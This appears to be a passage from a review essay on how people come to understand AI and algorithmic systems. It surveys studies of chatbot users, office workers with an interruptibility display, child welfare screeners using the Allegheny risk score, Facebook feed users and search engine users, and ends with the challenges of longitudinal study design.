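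Steyvers and colleagues measured people's calibration (whether, for example, answers they consider 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time) and discrimination (whether they are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones). Both improved when the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence, though people's confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the model's. The researchers applied this rule to judgements they had already collected, so the result does not show what people would learn from a chatbot that always followed it. Li and Steyvers found that people can quickly learn to use an AI's confidence score if they get feedback on every answer. But the length of an answer is a worse clue to whether it is right, and chatbot users often get no such feedback.

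Knowing how a chatbot produces its text may not help people catch its errors either. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a job application letter. A writing assistant suggested sentences from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers inserted a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five suggestions. Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant worked, for example that it filters the model's suggestions before displaying them.

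The people who saw the longer video did better on three questions about how the assistant worked. But their finished letters contained more language errors, and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word written. Rismani and colleagues suggest that feeling they understood the assistant may have made them trust it too much. Knowing the algorithm's rule had a similar effect in the credit study by Belton and colleagues.

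Several details make the result uncertain. Only 42% of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers found no significant effect of this difference on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but a study of 48 people could easily miss one. In a pilot with eight people, those who learned how the assistant worked accepted a smaller share of faulty suggestions. The longer video also did not teach people to expect grammar mistakes, so it did not directly help them learn the error boundary. Participants took the test of understanding before they wrote anything, so the experiment does not show what they learned from using the assistant.

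### Knowing one's own score

A person can know a lot about a chatbot and still misjudge how well she does with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge their own performance in two experiments, with 246 and 452 people, who solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. As Koch reports, people who used a language model in the first experiment scored about three points above a standard baseline but overestimated their scores by about four points. The lowest scorers usually overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared among people who had the model's help.

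These people may have overrated the model, their own ability to check its answers, or both. The size of the overestimate doesn't show which, so it doesn't measure the understanding gap for the chatbot. Still, a user who thinks nearly all her AI-assisted answers are right has little reason to look for the model's errors.

People sometimes underestimate how well they will do after using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of the six questions in a final test they would get right. On average, people who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and people who had worked with an AI assistant and no other support underestimated theirs by 0.53. The differences between the study's five groups were not significant. Both the group without AI and the group with only the assistant were also more confident, on average, in their right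 answers than in their wrong ones.

### Do frequent users predict better?

If use teaches people how a chatbot behaves, people who use one often should predict it better than people who rarely do. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, provide a direct comparison. In January 2025, they asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices, such as how much money to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average if it had to decide on a user's behalf. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the average choice of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. These are some of the averages:

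| Choice | People's own choice | Their prediction | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| The same, if the stranger gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by refusing to cooperate, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does. People expected GPT-4o to cooperate about half the time, but it hardly ever did.

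He and colleagues measure how close the average prediction came to the AI's choice with

accuracy = distance from people's choice / (distance from people's choice + distance from the AI's choice).

Accuracy is 1 if the prediction matches the AI's choice and 0 if it matches people's own choices. For the gift to a stranger, the prediction was 4.4 tokens from people's own choices and 17.2 from the AI's, so the accuracy was 4.4 / 21.6, or 0.20. This was the highest of the nine results, and the lowest was 0.08. Individuals also expected the AI's choices to resemble their own. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about three and a half more.

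People who used AI tools at least two days a week predicted GPT-4o's choices about as accurately as people who used them less. Paying for a subscription or having prior experience with GPT-4o itself also made little difference. The estimated effects were close to zero and fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. Frequent users also projected their own preferences onto the AI about as much as other people did. Participants who copied text from the study's web page had errors about 15% smaller than those who didn't, perhaps because some of them asked a chatbot for the answer.

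These comparisons do not follow people over time, and people who choose to use AI frequently may differ from others in ways that hide a benefit of use. The test was also far from what most people do with a chatbot. Someone who has asked ChatGPT for hundreds of recipes and emails has probably never seen it play a prisoner's dilemma. She might predict very well which emails it will get wrong, but He and colleagues asked only about economic choices.

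## What do people know after weeks or years of use?

Most experiments on how people learn about an algorithm last less than an hour. A loan officer may use the same algorithm for years, while colleagues talk about it and developers occasionally change it. Longer use could teach her things a short session would not, or turn her first guesses into habits. In the five-day study by Kulesza and colleagues, people who only used a music recommender got no better at a test of how to control it. Other researchers have studied longer use in offices, at a child welfare hotline and among people who use Facebook and search engines. Only one of these studies repeatedly asked the same people how the system worked.

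### Six weeks with a display on the door

*How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) studied eight office workers in a university's human resources department for six weeks. Screens outside four managers' offices ranged in colour from red (a bad time to interrupt) to green (a good time). A statistical model for each manager predicted how interruptible they were from signals such as typing, other computer activity and sound in the room. The models had learned from reports the managers made once an hour over the previous three months. In checks, their predictions matched the managers' own reports 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers kept the models fixed during the trial, so the workers had a stable system to learn about.

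The researchers interviewed each worker five times, once before the screens went up and then about once a week. They asked which signals the workers thought the system used and how it combined them, then compared the answers with the real models. The interviews tested whether workers understood how the system worked, but not whether they could predict the colour of a screen.

As the weeks passed, the workers named fewer wrong signals, so a larger share of those they named were correct. But the average number of correct signals hardly changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last.

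The workers did not always drop ideas for good reasons. One stopped believing that the system used cameras because that would be "too Big Brother". This was correct, but it was based on an assumption about what an employer would do, not on watching the display. Another had a conversation in her manager's office, saw that the screen did not change, and concluded that the system ignored sound. Sound was one of several signals, so one conversation was not enough to show whether it mattered.

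The workers' general theories of how the system worked stayed much the same throughout:

- Three thought it compared the manager's current activity with an average from the past, which was closest to the truth.
- Two thought it identified what the manager was doing and looked this up in a ranked list of activities.
- Two thought it went through a series of yes/no rules, such as turning red if the manager was on the phone.
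- One thought the manager set the colour by hand.

The last of these workers could explain away any mistake. For example, if the screen was red when the manager was free, the worker could assume that the manager had finished her work but not yet pressed the key.

For half of the workers, the screen also listed up to three signals that had most influenced the colour. These workers did not name significantly more correct signals than the other workers did. When they learned a new signal from the screen, they had nearly always forgotten it by the next interview. The worker who believed the manager chose the colour manually thought the list was there to justify that choice.

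The workers did learn about one weakness of the system, which they often mentioned in the interviews. It could not detect whether a manager was in the room, so the screen could be green outside an empty office. Anyone who walked up to the door saw at once that the screen was wrong, and the cause was easy to see. Li and Steyvers's participants, who learned within 50 trials when to trust an AI, had similarly clear and immediate feedback.

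After six weeks of use, several workers told Tullio and colleagues that they had little confidence in their own account of the system. The researchers did not ask workers to rate their understanding.

The trial was small and had no comparison group, so the interviews may have prompted some of the changes. The workers also had little need for the screens, since they could see whether a manager's door was open and listen for voices. In 43 short questionnaires completed at the doors, people reported relying on the display only nine times. A loan officer who must deal with every score might revise her theory more often.

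### Five years with a risk score

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have much more reason to learn how their algorithm behaves. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses public records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. A high score means a high risk that the authorities will later remove the child from the home. A call screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

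In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. The tool had been in use for about five years, and six of the 13 had worked with it since its introduction. The researchers inferred what the staff knew from what the staff said and did during two visits, and compared it with the tool's published documentation. They did not test the staff or follow them over time.

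Most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used, and one screener asked the interviewer what it took into account. The agency had deliberately told the staff little because it worried they might manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

Staff had therefore found their own ways to learn. After reading a family's history, screeners sometimes bet on the score before they ran the tool. They also ran it with and without a particular relative to see how much that person changed the score. When a score seemed strange, they discussed it across the open office. These habits gave them some of the advantages of a laboratory experiment, because they guessed first, saw the answer at once, and could change one input at a time.

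Kawakami and colleagues report that staff could often predict the score accurately, though they did not count how often. Many of the staff's beliefs about the inputs were at least partly right:

| What staff believed | What the documentation shows |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people on a report raise the score | True of parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims, but a larger number of children lowers it |
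| More contact with public services raises the score | True of some criminal and health records, but the tool stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some staff) | Wrong, as the tool has used it since 2018 |

The mistake about the number of people is easy to make. Adding a father with a long record can raise the score sharply, and it also makes the report longer. Someone who sees this often may conclude that every extra person, even a child, raises the score. Rerunning the tool would reveal the mistake only if they added a child and changed nothing else.

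The beliefs about welfare records and allegations would have been right before 2018. Some staff may have learned them from the old version, or from colleagues who had used it, and not noticed the change. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then reran an old case with new allegations of neglect and drug or alcohol abuse and saw the score go up.

After years of use, the staff still did not feel that they understood the tool. One compared relying on it to "religious faith", and many wanted to know which factors it used and how much each counted. Regularly finding that their guesses were wrong may have kept them modest. The tool also did things that nobody could explain. One supervisor ran it several times on the same case and saw the score drop from 14 to 7, although the inputs seemed unchanged.

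Staff were more confident that they knew when a score was wrong. They thought the tool gave families with many earlier reports scores that were too high, for example when separated parents kept reporting each other during a custody dispute. In one case, they thought the score was high because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The tool did not have this information, so the staff had good reason to doubt the score.

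It is hard to tell how many of these scores were wrong, though, because staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted what would happen over the next two years. A custody dispute might put a child in no immediate danger and still make a later removal more likely. A screener who called the high score a mistake because the child was safe would then be misjudging the tool's prediction.

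Staff also said they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to. This was because they had got used to it and had given up hope that their feedback would improve it, not because they had come to understand it. Some also felt pressured because analysts monitored how often they overrode high scores. A researcher who saw only the rise in agreement over the years could easily mistake it for growing trust.

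### Correcting scores without understanding them

A technical fault at the same hotline let researchers see how staff reacted to scores that were actually wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed records of 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. After the tool came into use in August 2016, the fault caused the tool to miscalculate some inputs, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been.

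Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with around 30% of the others. They adjusted less consistently for scores that were too high. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate reports labelled as the riskiest. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that should not have had it. At lower scores, there was no clear sign that staff discounted scores that were too high.

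Staff could have corrected these errors without knowing anything about when the tool failed, because they had heard the calls and could look up the families' records, which were still correct. Even a screener who ignored the score would have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low, because those families had more worrying records. Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58% of the cases that qualified for the label, and afterwards they investigated 71%, so they did not ignore the scores altogether. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, so they apparently did not notice it.

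De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred what staff knew from their decisions and did not follow individual screeners. They also treated the 17 months after the tool's introduction as a single period, so their analysis can't show whether anyone got better at catching wrong scores. These staff had learned to screen calls without a score, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. When Kawakami and colleagues later visited, five of the 13 staff said they had never done their current job without the tool.

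### Years on Facebook

People can use an algorithm every day and not know that it exists. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users, all but one of whom used the site at least once a day. An algorithm selected only some of their friends' posts to show in their news feeds. The researchers asked whether a public post by an imaginary friend called Sarah would appear in their feed, and why they might miss posts they wanted to see. The answers showed whether people knew about the selection, which is a very basic test of understanding.

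Twenty-five of the 40 participants did not know that Facebook hid some posts from their feeds. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Some had wrongly concluded that friends had left Facebook or had chosen not to share posts with them. When the researchers showed them the hidden posts, they discovered that these friends had been posting all along.

People who had been on Facebook for longer were no more likely to know about the algorithm. But those who knew visited the site 27 times a day on average, compared with seven times for the others. They were also more likely to post. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the algorithm. Facebook told them how many people each post had reached, so they could see that some posts reached more than others.

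Most of the 15 people who knew about the algorithm said they had worked this out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared in their feed much more than others. Seven had reasoned that there were too many posts to show them all. Three had learned about the algorithm from other people or the news.

These accounts suggest that some people learned that the algorithm existed by using Facebook, but the accounts rely on their memories of how they found out. The link between awareness and active use is also hard to interpret. All 15 people who knew about the algorithm had changed settings that affect the feed, but so had 19 of the 25 who did not know. Changing the settings was clearly not enough to make people aware of the algorithm, and people who already know that a feed is selective have more reason to look for the settings.

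People can also know that the algorithm exists without knowing how it works. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, which also draws on interviews with 40 Facebook users, describes ten "folk theories" of how the feed worked, some of them quite unexpected.

Eslami and colleagues contacted their participants again two to six months later, and 30 replied. Most had changed how they used Facebook, for example by switching to the most recent posts or by being more careful about what they "liked". But the researchers asked about habits and satisfaction, not knowledge. They had also already shown everyone how their feed differed from the full set of posts, so the changes show the effect of seeing that difference, not of a few more months of use.

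### Why heavy users may know more

A survey can compare many more people, but separating cause from effect is just as hard. *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps* (Cotter and Reisdorf, 2020) analysed answers from 2,018 American internet users in January 2017. People rated how much six factors influenced their search results, from 1 (no influence) to 4 (strong influence). The factors included their location, their past searches and the popularity of different websites. Cotter and Reisdorf treated higher ratings as a sign of more knowledge, because all six factors do affect the results.

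People who searched more often scored higher on knowledge, even after adjustment for education, income, age, gender, race and how good they thought they were at searching. But this link almost disappeared after further adjustment for how many purposes people used search engines for, such as finding news or entertainment. The number of purposes had the strongest link with knowledge. Among people who were alike on the other measures, those one standard deviation higher on this one scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on knowledge. The equivalent figure for education was 0.09.

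Cotter and Reisdorf conclude that searching for many purposes gives people several views of the algorithm, while searching often is not enough. That is plausible, but the study did not measure the two equally well. The frequency scale stopped at "more than once a day", and at least half of the sample chose that answer, so it could not distinguish someone who searched twice a day from someone who searched 50 times. The range measure asked how often people searched for each of eight purposes, so it also reflected how much they searched.

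Another weakness was that the knowledge test included no false factors, so a person who answered "strong influence" every time would get the highest possible score. Some people tend to choose high numbers on any scale, and they would appear to search for many purposes and to know a lot even if neither was true.

Even with perfect measures, heavy users could know more for reasons that have nothing to do with use. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are interested in technology. Interested people are more likely to be heavy users, and they are also more likely to know how search engines work because they read about them. Use itself teaches nobody anything:

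| | Heavy users who know | Light users who know |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in technology | 280 of 400 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Not interested | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Everyone | 310 of 500 (62%) | 190 of 500 (38%) |

Overall, heavy users are 24 percentage points more likely than light users to know how search engines work. But among people with the same level of interest, heavy and light users are equally likely to know. Without data on interest, it would seem that using search engines teaches people how they work.

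Education could produce the same illusion, since educated people may use search engines more and also learn about algorithms at school or work. Cotter and Reisdorf adjusted for education, so education probably does not explain much of their result. They did not adjust for interest in technology, and acknowledge that people who search for many purposes may also see more media coverage of algorithms. Knowledge could also lead to use, because someone who understands a search engine gets better results and finds more things to do with it.

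### Following people over time

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing the same people more than once, since a person's education and general interest in technology usually change little over a few months. In a workshop proposal, *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that single sessions miss how people's mental models develop. Early enthusiasm can also distort what people say about a new tool. But studies that last for months are difficult to run, because researchers have to keep participants from dropping out, fix faults as they appear, and record what people do without watching them constantly.

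The AI system may also change during the study. Tullio and colleagues could freeze their models, but a researcher who studies a commercial chatbot usually can't. If a user predicts the chatbot's answers badly at the end of the study, she may have learned little, or she may have learned how an earlier version behaves. To tell which, the researcher could save the chatbot's answers to the test questions at the start and end of the study, then compare the user's predictions with both sets.

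Dropout can make using a system seem more or less instructive than it is. Suppose 100 people start using a system and 30 of them understand it. If half of the other 70 give up in frustration, 65 users remain, and the share who understand the system rises from 30% to 46% even though nobody has learned anything.

People can also stop using an algorithm because of what they learn about it. One participant in Eslami and colleagues' study stopped using Facebook after she found out that it had been hiding posts from her. A later survey of Facebook users would have missed her, although she knew more about the feed than many who stayed. Researchers therefore need to compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones and, if possible, test people who have stopped. They still need a comparison group, such as the people who start later in the staggered design that Wang and Baiocchi propose.
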